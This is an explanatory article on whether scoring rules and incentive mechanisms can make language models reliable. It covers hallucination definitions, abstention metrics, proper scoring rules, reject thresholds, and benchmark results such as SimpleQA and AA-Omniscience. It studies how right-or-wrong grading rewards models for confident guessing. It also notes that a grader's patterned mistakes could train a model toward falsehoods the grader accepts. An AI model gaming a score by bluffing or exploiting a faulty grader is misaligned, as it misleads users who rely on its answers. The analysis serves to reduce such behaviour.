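# Can incentive mechanisms make AI language models reliable, and do they rule out hallucination?

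## What do "hallucination", "reliable" and "incentive mechanism" mean here?

A large language model is a computer program that replies to a user by writing text one word, or part of a word, at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on these models, and people often ask them factual questions. Some of their answers are false but sound as fluent and confident as the correct ones. Researchers call these confident falsehoods hallucinations.

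One influential explanation of hallucination is that tests reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. If this explanation is right, better rules for rewarding and scoring models ought to make them more reliable. How much more reliable, and whether any rules could eliminate hallucination, depends a good deal on definitions, because authors use both "hallucination" and "reliable" for several different things.

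### How developers build and choose a model

Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model predicts each word in an enormous body of text from the words before it. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numerical connection strengths that determine its output, so that the word that came next gets a higher probability. The model's probability for a whole text, p, is the product of its probabilities for each word given the preceding ones, p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × p(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × …. Pretraining lowers the average of −log p over the training texts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

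OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) stresses that pretraining doesn't label statements as true or false. The model learns to match patterns in examples of fluent language, which works for spelling because its patterns recur constantly. But a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has only been pretrained may complete "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on" with a made-up but correctly formatted date.

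Pretraining produces a base model, which is already a crude chatbot because it can write a reply by repeatedly predicting the next word. In post-training, developers refine this model by training it further on chosen examples and by using reinforcement learning, in which a numerical reward makes some outputs more likely and a penalty makes others less likely. The reward may come from people's preferences between replies, or from an automatic check where one exists, as in mathematics and programming. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers alternate between such training and tests until the model meets their specifications.

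Those tests also influence how models are built. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, and developers compete on the public ones. According to Kalai and colleagues, developers in effect optimise benchmark scores at every stage, including the choice of data, architecture and algorithm. It is hard to get a training method adopted if it reduces falsehoods but lowers the headline score.

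### Hallucination, narrow and broad

On 11 November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, "What does PGGB stand for?" GPT-5 gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 described a "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" that trades on the New York Stock Exchange, though the initials of that name are not PGGB. DeepSeek began with "Of course!" and answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none admitted ignorance or asked where the user had seen the letters. The paper's opening diagram includes a real body with those initials, the Production Guild of Great Britain.

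These are hallucinations in the narrow sense that Kalai and colleagues use, which covers only plausible falsehoods stated with confidence. Gibberish is an error but not a hallucination, because it isn't plausible and would mislead nobody. "Possibly a trade body, but I'm not sure" doesn't count either, because it isn't stated with confidence. A wild guess that happened to land on the Production Guild would not be a hallucination, because it would be true, even if the model had produced it in exactly the same way as the wrong answers.

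Other papers define hallucination differently. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a survey of definitions across fourteen bibliographic databases that found no consistent usage. It also cites philosophers who reject the word, arguing that a model is indifferent to truth and does not misperceive anything. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. To show how far its meanings have since diverged, they describe a user who gives a model a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, then asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries may call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies factual question-answering may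 call it correct.

Liu and colleagues propose that anyone who measures hallucination should first name a reference world (a document, a database, the facts at large) and a rule for settling conflicts between sources. An output then hallucinates if at least one of its claims is false by that standard. So far this fits the PGGB answers. But they exclude "incentive errors", cases where a model may register its own uncertainty yet answers confidently because training or prompting pushed it to. This exclusion is hard to reconcile with their formal definition, which considers only whether a claim is false, not why the model made it. It would also mean that many of the errors Kalai and colleagues blame on scoring don't count as hallucinations.

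*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) uses "hallucination" in the broadest sense. Its terminology note defines the word in the familiar way, as output that is incorrect, inconsistent or unsupported by the training data. Its theorems, however, are about excess confidence, where the finished answer carries more certainty than the parts of the model that contributed to it can justify. Karpowicz says explicitly that such an answer can be factually correct, so a model could hallucinate in this sense on every question without ever saying anything false. Two theorems that both "prove that hallucination is unavoidable" may therefore be about almost entirely different things.

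### What to count when a model may decline to answer

An abstention is a reply that declines to answer. In *Know Your Limits*, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) treat abstention as a spectrum, with "I don't know" at one end and partial abstentions, such as refusing and then guessing anyway, further along. They also include refusals for safety reasons, which have little to do with ignorance. For questions with a single right answer, it is enough to classify each reply as correct, wrong or an abstention.

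OpenAI published such a breakdown for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. Scaled to 100 questions, with the percentages worked out from the counts, it looks like this:

| Per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong answers | 26 | 75 |
| Abstentions | 52 | 1 |
| Coverage (share of questions answered) | 48% | 99% |
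| Accuracy on all questions | 22% | 24% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 46% | 24% |

o4-mini is two points more accurate than the first model across all questions, the usual headline figure, but it makes almost three times as many errors. The first model is more accurate on the questions each model answered, with 22 correct out of 48 against o4-mini's 24 out of 99. The first model's error rate also depends on the denominator, and is 26% of all questions, the measure OpenAI uses, or 54% of the questions it answered. A reader therefore needs to know which denominator a reported "hallucination rate" uses.

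None of these figures alone shows which model abstains better. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first model gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, against 8% for the second, but the second has the higher overall accuracy, 72% against 4.95%. The second model might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident. Withholding answers at random also lowers the error count. If o4-mini withheld a random half of its answers, its errors would drop from 75 to about 37, but its accuracy on the questions it answered would stay at 24%. Zhang and colleagues therefore report coverage, the share of questions answered, together with the error rate among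 answered questions, and compare methods only at equal coverage.

Abstaining well takes some indication of how likely an answer is to be right. Such probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the answers are actually right. Kalai and colleagues explain this with a weather forecaster, an example borrowed from the statistician Dawid. The forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, about 20% of the days with a 20% forecast, and so on. This doesn't require much knowledge. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Similarly, if o4-mini had attached a probability of 24% to each of its answers, it would have been well calibrated on average but wrong just as often. The probability would still have given users a warning they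 could act on, and it could have been compared with a confidence threshold, which is the minimum probability of being right that makes answering worth the risk.

### Mechanisms, and where they act on models

In mechanism design, economists start from a goal and look for the rules that best achieve it. Leonid Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson won the 2007 economics prize for this work. According to the prize's *Popular information* page, Hurwicz defined a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages and a rule set in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. Participants hold private information and will misreport it if they benefit from doing so. Rules are incentive compatible when they make honest reporting each participant's best strategy or, as the prize's summary *Mechanism design theory* puts it, when it is optimal for participants "to put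 their cards on the table".

Many sensible-looking rules fail this test. In the example on the *Popular information* page, Erika owns a piano that Peter might buy, and neither knows what it is worth to the other. Each writes down a price, and if Peter's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. Suppose the piano is worth 500 dollars to Erika. If she writes 520 instead, she loses a sale only when Peter's bid is between 500 and 520, and that sale would have earned her at most 10 dollars. Whenever Peter bids above 520, she earns 10 dollars more. So she writes more than the piano is worth to her, and Peter, by the same reasoning, writes less than it is worth to him. If each valuation is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1,000 dollars, then in the best equilibrium they trade only when Peter values the piano at least 250 dollars more than Erika does, so they miss every sale with a smaller gain.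 Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, in this situation, no mechanism with voluntary participation produces a sale in exactly those cases where both sides would benefit.

For language models, the designer is a developer or benchmark author, the message is an answer or an abstention, and the outcome is a number of points. The private information is whatever inside the model indicates how likely the answer is to be right. The analogy is imperfect because Erika wants money, but a model doesn't necessarily act to maximise points. "Incentive" here is often shorthand for selection pressure, and a theorem about agents who maximise their payoff applies to a model only to the extent that training has made it behave that way.

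Incentives act in three places. The first is the reward in post-training. Zhang and colleagues describe TruthRL, which gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. Their own method gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know", and leaves abstention to a separate filter afterwards. The second is the score people use to compare finished models. It influences developers, who decide what to build and release, so Kalai and colleagues call better evaluation a problem of mechanism design. The third is the payoffs among several models, or among the parts of a single one. Karpowicz pictures the inside of a model as an "auction of ideas", in which components with partial knowledge bid to influence the answer.

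### Truthful reports and true ones

Incentive compatibility secures honesty, but an honest report can still be false. A witness might sincerely swear that the car leaving the scene was blue when it was white, having misjudged the color under yellow street lamps. The report is truthful because it matches what the witness believes, but it is false. A second witness, who also took the car for blue, says "white" to protect a friend, and so gives a true report that is not truthful. Better court rules might prevent the lie, but they would not correct the mistake caused by the lighting.

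Like an honest but mistaken witness, a language model can faithfully report what it has learned and still be wrong. If its training data repeatedly gave the wrong year for a treaty, its internal signals may strongly favor that year, and a scoring rule that rewards faithful reporting of those signals will lead it to give the wrong year with high confidence. Rewards can also make a model better at finding right answers, which changes what it has to report rather than how honestly it reports it.

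An answer has support if it follows from a given body of evidence, such as a document the user has supplied. Karpowicz distinguishes support from truth. A faithful summary of a mistaken article is supported but false, and a lucky guess is true but unsupported.

### Three readings of "reliable"

In the weakest sense of "reliable", a model is more reliable if it makes fewer errors on average. By that measure, gpt-5-thinking-mini clearly improved on o4-mini, giving 26 wrong answers per 100 questions compared with o4-mini's 75.

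Under a stricter reading, the error rate among the answers given must stay below a set limit, for instance at most 5% wrong. On SimpleQA, more than half of the newer model's answers were wrong. Such a limit also needs a stated population of questions, because the error rate on country capitals is a poor guide to the rate on obscure birthdays. Kalai and colleagues add that errors differ in severity, since a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift.

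The strictest reading is that the model never gives a false answer. An impossibility theorem can refute this reading most easily, since one unavoidable falsehood is enough. It is also the easiest to satisfy. Horokh and Rizzo (2026) observe in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai, that a model which replies "I don't know" to everything never hallucinates. OpenAI relies on the same fact when it argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain. But this works only when the model detects its uncertainty, and a model that is 99% confident in a false date has no cue to abstain. A guarantee of no false answers therefore means little without a figure for coverage, the share of questions the model answers.

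## What scoring rule makes it pay to admit ignorance?

Whether a model does better by answering or abstaining depends on the probability p that its best answer is right and on how the test awards points. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. The expected score is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p for answering and 0 for "I don't know", so answering gives a higher expected score whenever p is above zero. Someone who guesses a stranger's birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, for an expected score of about 0.0027, compared with 0 for leaving the question blank.

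Kalai and colleagues prove this for any beliefs the test-taker might have. They assume that the list of plausible replies is finite and that at least one reply other than an abstention would earn the point. The replies' chances of earning the point must then add up to at least 1, so at least one reply has a positive chance, and giving it beats abstaining. The second assumption excludes trick questions whose official answer is "I don't know". The proof also treats the test-taker as unsure about what the grader will accept, so p is the probability that the grader accepts the answer. This equals the probability that the answer is true only if the grader is right.

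A better-informed model has fewer occasions to guess, but it still has an incentive to guess when it doesn't know the answer. OpenAI points out that the proof also covers models that search the web, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search doesn't find the answer. Some questions can't be answered, so OpenAI doesn't expect accuracy to reach 100% at any model size.

### Putting a price on errors

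The obvious remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. The expected score for answering is now

p − L(1 − p).

This is positive when p(1 + L) > L, that is, when p > L/(1 + L). The right-hand side is the confidence threshold t. With L = 3, t is 0.75. A model whose best answer has a 60% chance of being right can expect 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points for giving it, so it should abstain. At 80% the expected score is 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = +0.2, and it should answer. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 0.5, a penalty of 9 at 0.9 and a penalty of 99 at 0.99. (OpenAI's 2025 paper pairs t = 0.75 with a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

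Examiners have long used such penalties on people. OpenAI lists India's JEE, NEET and GATE entrance exams, the AMC mathematics contests in the United States, and earlier versions of the SAT and GRE. On a test with five options per question, deducting a quarter of a point for a wrong answer sets the break-even confidence at t = 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, which is the chance that a blind guess is right. Blind guessing then gains nothing on average, but a student who can rule out even one option should still guess. A penalty that only offsets blind guessing is therefore much too weak to deter doubtful answers.

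The SimpleQA results for two OpenAI models also show that a penalty can be large enough to correct a ranking but too small to discourage most guesses. Without a penalty, o4-mini leads gpt-5-thinking-mini by 24 points to 22 per 100 questions. Deducting only 0.05 points per error puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead, by 20.7 to 20.25, because it made 26 errors and o4-mini made 75. But L = 0.05 means t ≈ 0.048, so a model that maximised this score would still give any answer with a 5% chance of being right. At L = 1, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4 and o4-mini scores −51, while a program that always answered "I don't know" would score 0.

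Instead of penalizing errors, a tester can give partial credit for abstentions. Kalai and colleagues show that the two methods are equivalent. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention t and an error 0. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t), the last of which is −L. With t = 0.75, the scores 1, 0.75 and 0 become 1, 0 and −3. Since 1 − t is positive, this rescaling never changes which option has the higher expected score, so the best choice is the same at every p. Kalai and colleagues prefer the partial-credit version because people find it easier to grasp: if a blank earns 75% credit, it is better to answer when you are more than 75% sure. However, it makes poor results look respectable, since a model that averages 0.70 on that scale has done worse than one that never answers and scores 0.75.

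The threshold rule is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject an input instead of classifying it, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2023) credits that work with the cost-based model still in use. Suppose a misclassification has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a smaller loss, d. If the most probable class has probability p, accepting it has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the system should reject whenever 1 − p exceeds d. In the scoring above, an abstention scores 1 point less than a correct answer and an error scores 1 + L points less. Dividing both losses by 1 + L gives d = 1/(1 + L), and Chow's rule then gives the same threshold, L/(1 + L).

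Chow's rule also gives the fewest errors for any given number of rejections. Any other rule that rejects the same number must accept some input with a lower p than one it rejects, and swapping the two would reduce the expected number of errors.

None of this settles how large the penalty L should be. Horokh and Rizzo note that scoring +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, as Anthropic did in 2026, still rewards guessing at 51% confidence. They add that a wrong birthday may be harmless in small talk but dangerous in a hospital that uses the date to match a patient to a treatment. The question can be worded identically in both cases, so no penalty based on the question alone fits both. Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, which state the penalty in the question, so that a model at least has the information it needs to work out the confidence threshold t.

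### Scoring a stated probability

A model's decision to answer or abstain at one threshold reveals very little about p. At t = 0.75, the model should answer if its chance of being right is 76%, and also if it is 99%. A user who wants to know p can ask for it, but then the scoring rule has to reward the model for reporting it accurately.

Statisticians and economists solved this problem for human forecasters with proper scoring rules. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the distribution they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Proper rules are therefore incentive compatible. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy characterised them for finite sets of outcomes in 1956, and researchers in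 meteorology, economics and psychology adopted them in the 1970s.

The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared distance between the stated probability and what happened. Say a model believes that its answer is right with probability p but reports x. If the answer is right, the loss is (1 − x)², and if it is wrong, the loss is x². The expected loss is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p − 2px + x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

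Only the term (x − p)² depends on the report x. It is zero when x = p and positive otherwise, so honest reporting is the only way to minimize expected loss. If the belief is 0.6, reporting 0.6 gives an expected loss of 0.24, reporting 1 (certainty) gives 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40, and reporting a noncommittal 0.5 gives 0.25.

The remaining term, p(1 − p), is the loss from not knowing. Honest reporting doesn't reduce it, and it shrinks only if the model finds out more. An improved Brier score therefore doesn't show by itself which of the two terms fell.

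A small change can make a scoring rule improper. If the loss is the plain distance between the report and the outcome, without squaring, the expected loss is p(1 − x) + (1 − p)x. This is a straight line in x, so the best report is always at one end of the scale. With a belief of 0.6, an honest report has an expected loss of 0.48, while a false claim of certainty has an expected loss of only 0.40. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, gives a stranger example. An urn holds a red, a green and a blue ball, and one is drawn at random. A forecaster who gives each color a probability of one third is off by 2/3 on the color drawn and by 1/3 on each of the others, a total of 4/3. A forecaster who absurdly gives every color a probability of zero does better whichever ball is drawn, with a total of 1.

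Another proper rule is the log score, whose loss is −ln of the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred. Pretraining already uses this rule, and Kalai and colleagues cite results showing that this kind of training leads to calibration. But in pretraining the model predicts which word comes next in a document, not whether a statement is true.

A weather forecaster can't choose whether it rains, but a language model chooses the answer whose probability it then states. If the reward were only the Brier score on that probability, a model could give an answer that is certainly wrong, state 0% confidence, and incur no loss. Kalai and colleagues make a similar objection to calibration error as a measure of hallucination. A model that always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero if it is wrong every time, and the worst possible calibration error if it is right every time.

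The loophole closes if a right answer also earns a point. With an honest report, the expected score is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

### Proper scores are built from thresholds

The Brier score is a sum of answer-or-abstain scores. Levinstein explains the connection with the example of Alice, who is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. If she carries it, she loses 1 unit of utility if it rains and 2 if it stays dry. If she leaves it, she loses 4 if it rains and nothing otherwise. If x is her probability of rain, carrying it has an expected value of x − 2 and leaving it has −4x, so she should carry it when x > 2/5. Carrying it on a dry day loses her 2 units more than leaving it, and leaving it on a rainy day loses her 4 − 1 = 3 more than carrying it. The threshold is the first of these losses divided by their sum, 2/(2 + 3).

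If a model must answer or abstain, and the penalty is L for a wrong answer and 1 for withholding a right one, it should answer when its confidence is above the threshold t = L/(L + 1). Dividing both penalties by 1 + L gives the standard form, with a penalty of t for a wrong answer and 1 − t for a missed right one. This score is proper, but not strictly. A model can't lower its expected penalty by reporting a confidence on the wrong side of t, but any two reports on the same side get the same score.

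Now suppose that a model reports x once, and someone uses that number for decisions at every threshold from 0 to 1, answering wherever x exceeds t. A weight m(t) says how much the decisions at each threshold matter. If the answer is right, the losses come from the thresholds above x, where it was withheld. If it is wrong, they come from the thresholds below x:

- loss if right = ∫ from x to 1 of (1 − t) m(t) dt
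- loss if wrong = ∫ from 0 to x of t m(t) dt

A constant weight m(t) = 2 gives the penalties (1 − x)² and x², which make up the Brier score. The weight m(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)), which is heaviest near 0 and 1, gives −ln x and −ln(1 − x), the log score. If every interval of thresholds has some weight, any misreport leads to a worse decision at some thresholds, so the rule is strictly proper.

Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, proved that this construction covers all proper scoring rules for yes-or-no events. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives a short proof for the smooth case. Write a₁(x) for the score that a report x earns if the answer is right and a₀(x) for the score if it is wrong. If honesty is best for someone with belief t, the expected score must be flat at x = t, so

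t a₁′(t) + (1 − t) a₀′(t) = 0.

This fixes the ratio of the two slopes at every t, so they must be (1 − t)m(t) and −t m(t) for some common factor m(t), which is the weight on the threshold t.

Choosing a proper score also means choosing which decisions matter. Levinstein's example is the chance that his house burns down within a year. The difference between 0.01 and 0.0001 affects how much he would pay for insurance, but the difference between one in a million and one in ten million wouldn't change what he does. The log score gives significant weight to both differences, so it only partly fits his situation.

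The result also applies to test design. OpenAI remarks that the stated thresholds could be "somewhat arbitrary or even random". If a tester drew the threshold t uniformly between 0 and 1 and gave t points for abstaining, a model that answered whenever its probability x exceeded t would have an average loss of exactly half the Brier loss for reporting x. A test could therefore reward honest probabilities without asking the model to state them, provided it varied the threshold widely enough.

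### What a maximised score guarantees

Suppose a model is calibrated and always makes the choice with the higher expected score. It then answers only when its confidence p is at least t. Because it is calibrated, its accuracy on the questions it answers equals its average confidence on them, which is at least t. At most 1 − t = 1/(1 + L) of its answers are therefore wrong, which is 25% for L = 3, 10% for L = 9 and 1% for L = 99.

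The argument can also be made without a theory of how the model decides. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, notes that, on the scale where a blank earns t, the gain over always abstaining equals coverage × (accuracy on answered questions − t). A model that answers half the questions and gets 85% of those right, with t = 0.75, gains 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 per question. Coverage can't be negative, so a positive gain requires accuracy above t. Any model that scores better than always abstaining therefore has an error rate below 1/(1 + L) on the questions it answered in that test, whether or not it is calibrated.

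Penalizing wrong answers can limit errors without eliminating them. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, its best answer to each has an 80% chance of being right, and the penalty for a wrong answer is L = 3. The model should answer all of them. It can expect about 80 right and 20 wrong answers, for a score of 80 − 60 = +20, and no other policy available to it does better. If it states its answers without expressing uncertainty, those 20 wrong answers are hallucinations, even though the incentive has worked as designed.

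Raising the penalty removes them, but the model also gives fewer correct answers. The table shows the expected results for a calibrated model that maximises its score on 400 questions, in four groups of 100 with p equal to 0.98, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Wrong among answered | Upper limit 1/(1+L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 248 | 152 | 38% | 100% |
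| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 238 | 62 | 21% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 50% | 178 | 22 | 11% | 25% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 25% | 98 | 2 | 2% | 10% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0% | 0 | 0 | – | 1% |

The actual error rates are well under the limit because many answers are well above the threshold. The early increases in the penalty give the best trade-off. Going from no penalty to L = 1 removes 90 errors and loses only 10 right answers, while the last step removes 2 errors and loses 98 right answers. With any finite penalty, a model will still answer when p is high enough, even if it is below 1. As L grows without limit, only certain answers remain.

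A severe penalty need not reduce coverage if the model can become certain with good reason. OpenAI describes a program with a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers. It answers questions such as the chemical symbol for gold, does sums such as 3 + 8, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program could keep answering the questions it can handle at any L. If a model could look up the answers in the table's 0.8 group and raise its chance of being right to 0.995, it would still answer those questions at L = 99. If it only became more confident, and was still right 80% of the time, it would score an average of 0.8 − 99 × 0.2 = −19 points per answer.

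### The assumptions behind the limit

Applying the limit of 1/(1 + L) to a model in use requires four assumptions, any of which can be false: the model maximises the score, its probabilities are calibrated, the grader is right, and users ask questions like those used to tune it.

A penalty in a rubric affects a model's behavior only if training makes the model respond to it, or if the model reads the stated penalty and acts accordingly, and neither is guaranteed. The small open models that Moon tested barely changed how often they abstained when the stated threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9. A model may also be rewarded elsewhere for sounding sure, for example by raters who like confident replies, and then the threshold rule is no longer its best policy under all its rewards combined.

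A model whose probabilities are too high can follow the rule perfectly and still exceed the error limit. Suppose L = 3 and the model assigns a probability of 0.8 to answers that are right only 60% of the time. It gives all of those answers, loses an average of 0.6 points on each, and is wrong on 40% of them, when the limit is 25%. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data. For a language model, that might mean a stricter threshold for questions about birthdays than for questions about capitals.

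A faulty grader loosens the limit on false answers even if the model is perfectly calibrated about what the grader will accept. Suppose the grader passes every true answer and a random half of the false ones. An answer that is true with probability p then earns the point with probability p + (1 − p)/2. At t = 0.75, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever p > 0.5, so up to half of the answers given could be false, twice the intended limit. Worse, if the grader's mistakes follow a pattern, training can push a model toward the falsehoods the grader accepts.

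A model that is calibrated on one mix of questions may also be miscalibrated on another. Suppose a model answers 50 questions about capitals and 50 about birthdays, each with 0.8 confidence, and gets all the capitals right but only 30 of the birthdays. It is right on 80 of the 100, so it is calibrated over the whole set, and its 20% error rate is within the limit for L = 3. For users who ask only about birthdays, the error rate is 40%.

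## Do the benchmarks that developers compete on reward reliability?

An error penalty affects a model's behavior only if someone has a reason to build a model that does well under it. For public benchmarks, developers have that reason because they want to rank high on the leaderboards.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give essentially no credit for abstaining. On SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, a patch that doesn't work gets the same score as an admission that the model couldn't find the bug. The other benchmarks they checked were Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-level questions, and all the tests on two curated leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard.

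The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. "I don't know" would probably get 3 or 4, so even here a model may score higher by making something up.

The ten benchmarks were chosen for their influence in mid-2025, not at random. HELM as a whole contains hundreds of tests, and a few do reward abstention. In one, the model reads about a Christian and a Muslim fleeing a bombing and must say who planted the bomb. The correct option is that nobody can tell. But that test is on HELM's safety leaderboard, not on the capabilities leaderboard that HELM lists first. Three of the paper's four authors work or have worked for OpenAI, which has an interest in how models are ranked, though the scoring rules they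 describe are public and easy to check.

### What happens when the question states the scoring

When Kalai and colleagues reran the SimpleQA comparison between o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, o4-mini was again more accurate. It got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. They then added an instruction to each question telling the model to make its best guess, because only correct answers would earn credit.

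GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. It could therefore already answer slightly more questions correctly than o4-mini, but abstaining had lowered its score. Its abstentions were still justified, because of the about 62 extra answers it gave per hundred questions, about 6 were right and 56 were wrong.

This is the simplest kind of open rubric. The paper's main experiment tests whether open rubrics would also make it worthwhile for a developer to adopt a technique that reduces hallucination. The technique is a consistency check in which the model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. It gives the first answer if they agree and replies "I don't know" otherwise.

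In February 2026, they tried this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four models, first with the plain questions (a closed rubric) and then with the rubric stated. The table gives the average score per question without and with the check. L is the number of points deducted for an error.

| Model | Closed, L = 0 (accuracy) | Closed, L = 1 | Open, L = 0 | Open, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
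| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Most leaderboards would show the first column, where the check makes every model look worse. The second column is accuracy minus the error rate, so subtracting it from the first gives the error rate. With the check, Gemini 3 Pro's errors fall from 28% of questions to 9%, but it also gives 10 fewer right answers per hundred questions. A developer who cares about the accuracy column would leave the check out, and some developers do advertise accuracy. Kalai and colleagues cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example, and note that SimpleQA's creators didn't intend accuracy to be the headline figure.

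With an open rubric, the check raises every model's score at every penalty tested, including L = 3 and L = 9, which supports the proposal. The check also raises the scores of all four models in the second column, where they weren't told about the penalty. So the penalty alone is enough to reverse the developer's incentive.

Stating the rubric matters most at L = 0, where it removes the loss of accuracy. Since the rubric there tells the model never to abstain, the experimenters replaced the consistency check with a prompt to pick the better of the two answers. The third column shows that a developer could ship one system that abstains when a test penalizes errors and guesses when it doesn't, without scoring lower on either kind of test. It doesn't show that abstaining can raise accuracy.

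Stating the rubric also corrects a bias against cautious models. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 to guess raised its accuracy by nine points and moved it from 12 points behind GPT-5 and Grok 4 to within 4 points of them.

All four models were overconfident at the larger penalties, even though they had been told what the penalties were. Without the check, they all had negative scores at L = 3 and L = 9, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher. Fewer than 75% of the answers they gave at L = 3 were right, and fewer than 90% at L = 9.

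The experiment shows which technique a score-maximising company would choose, but it did not test what companies actually choose. The best evidence of how developers behave when a public ranking does penalize errors comes from a benchmark that began in November 2025.

### A leaderboard that deducts points for errors

AA-Omniscience is a test of factual knowledge run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics and are drawn from academic and industry sources (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The test uses the L = 1 rule, so a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and an abstention counts 0. The total is scaled to run from −100 to 100. In its launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis gives the same reason for penalizing errors as Kalai and colleagues.

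In the first results, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and Claude 4.1 Opus led with a score barely above zero. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then took the lead with 13 points, and The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported only four positive scores among 40 models.

A year later, the best score is 67, held by Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The model got 79% of all the questions right, on a revised set that leaves out questions most models had come to answer correctly. There is little sign that developers simply trained on the public questions, since scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models.

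How much of this improvement is better knowledge, and how much is better judgment about when to answer? The company also reports a "hallucination rate", which it defines as wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't correct. It is meant to capture how often a model makes something up when it doesn't know. From the published figures one can work out roughly what the two Claude models did:

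| Per 100 questions | Claude 4.1 Opus (November 2025) | Claude Fable 5.2 (late 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 36 | 79 |
| Wrong | 31 | 12 |
| Abstained or partly correct | 33 | 9 |
| Hallucination rate as defined here | 48% | 57% |

The newer model makes far fewer errors, but it is, if anything, more likely to guess when it can't answer correctly. Nearly all of its improvement comes from greater knowledge. The question sets differ, so the comparison is rough.

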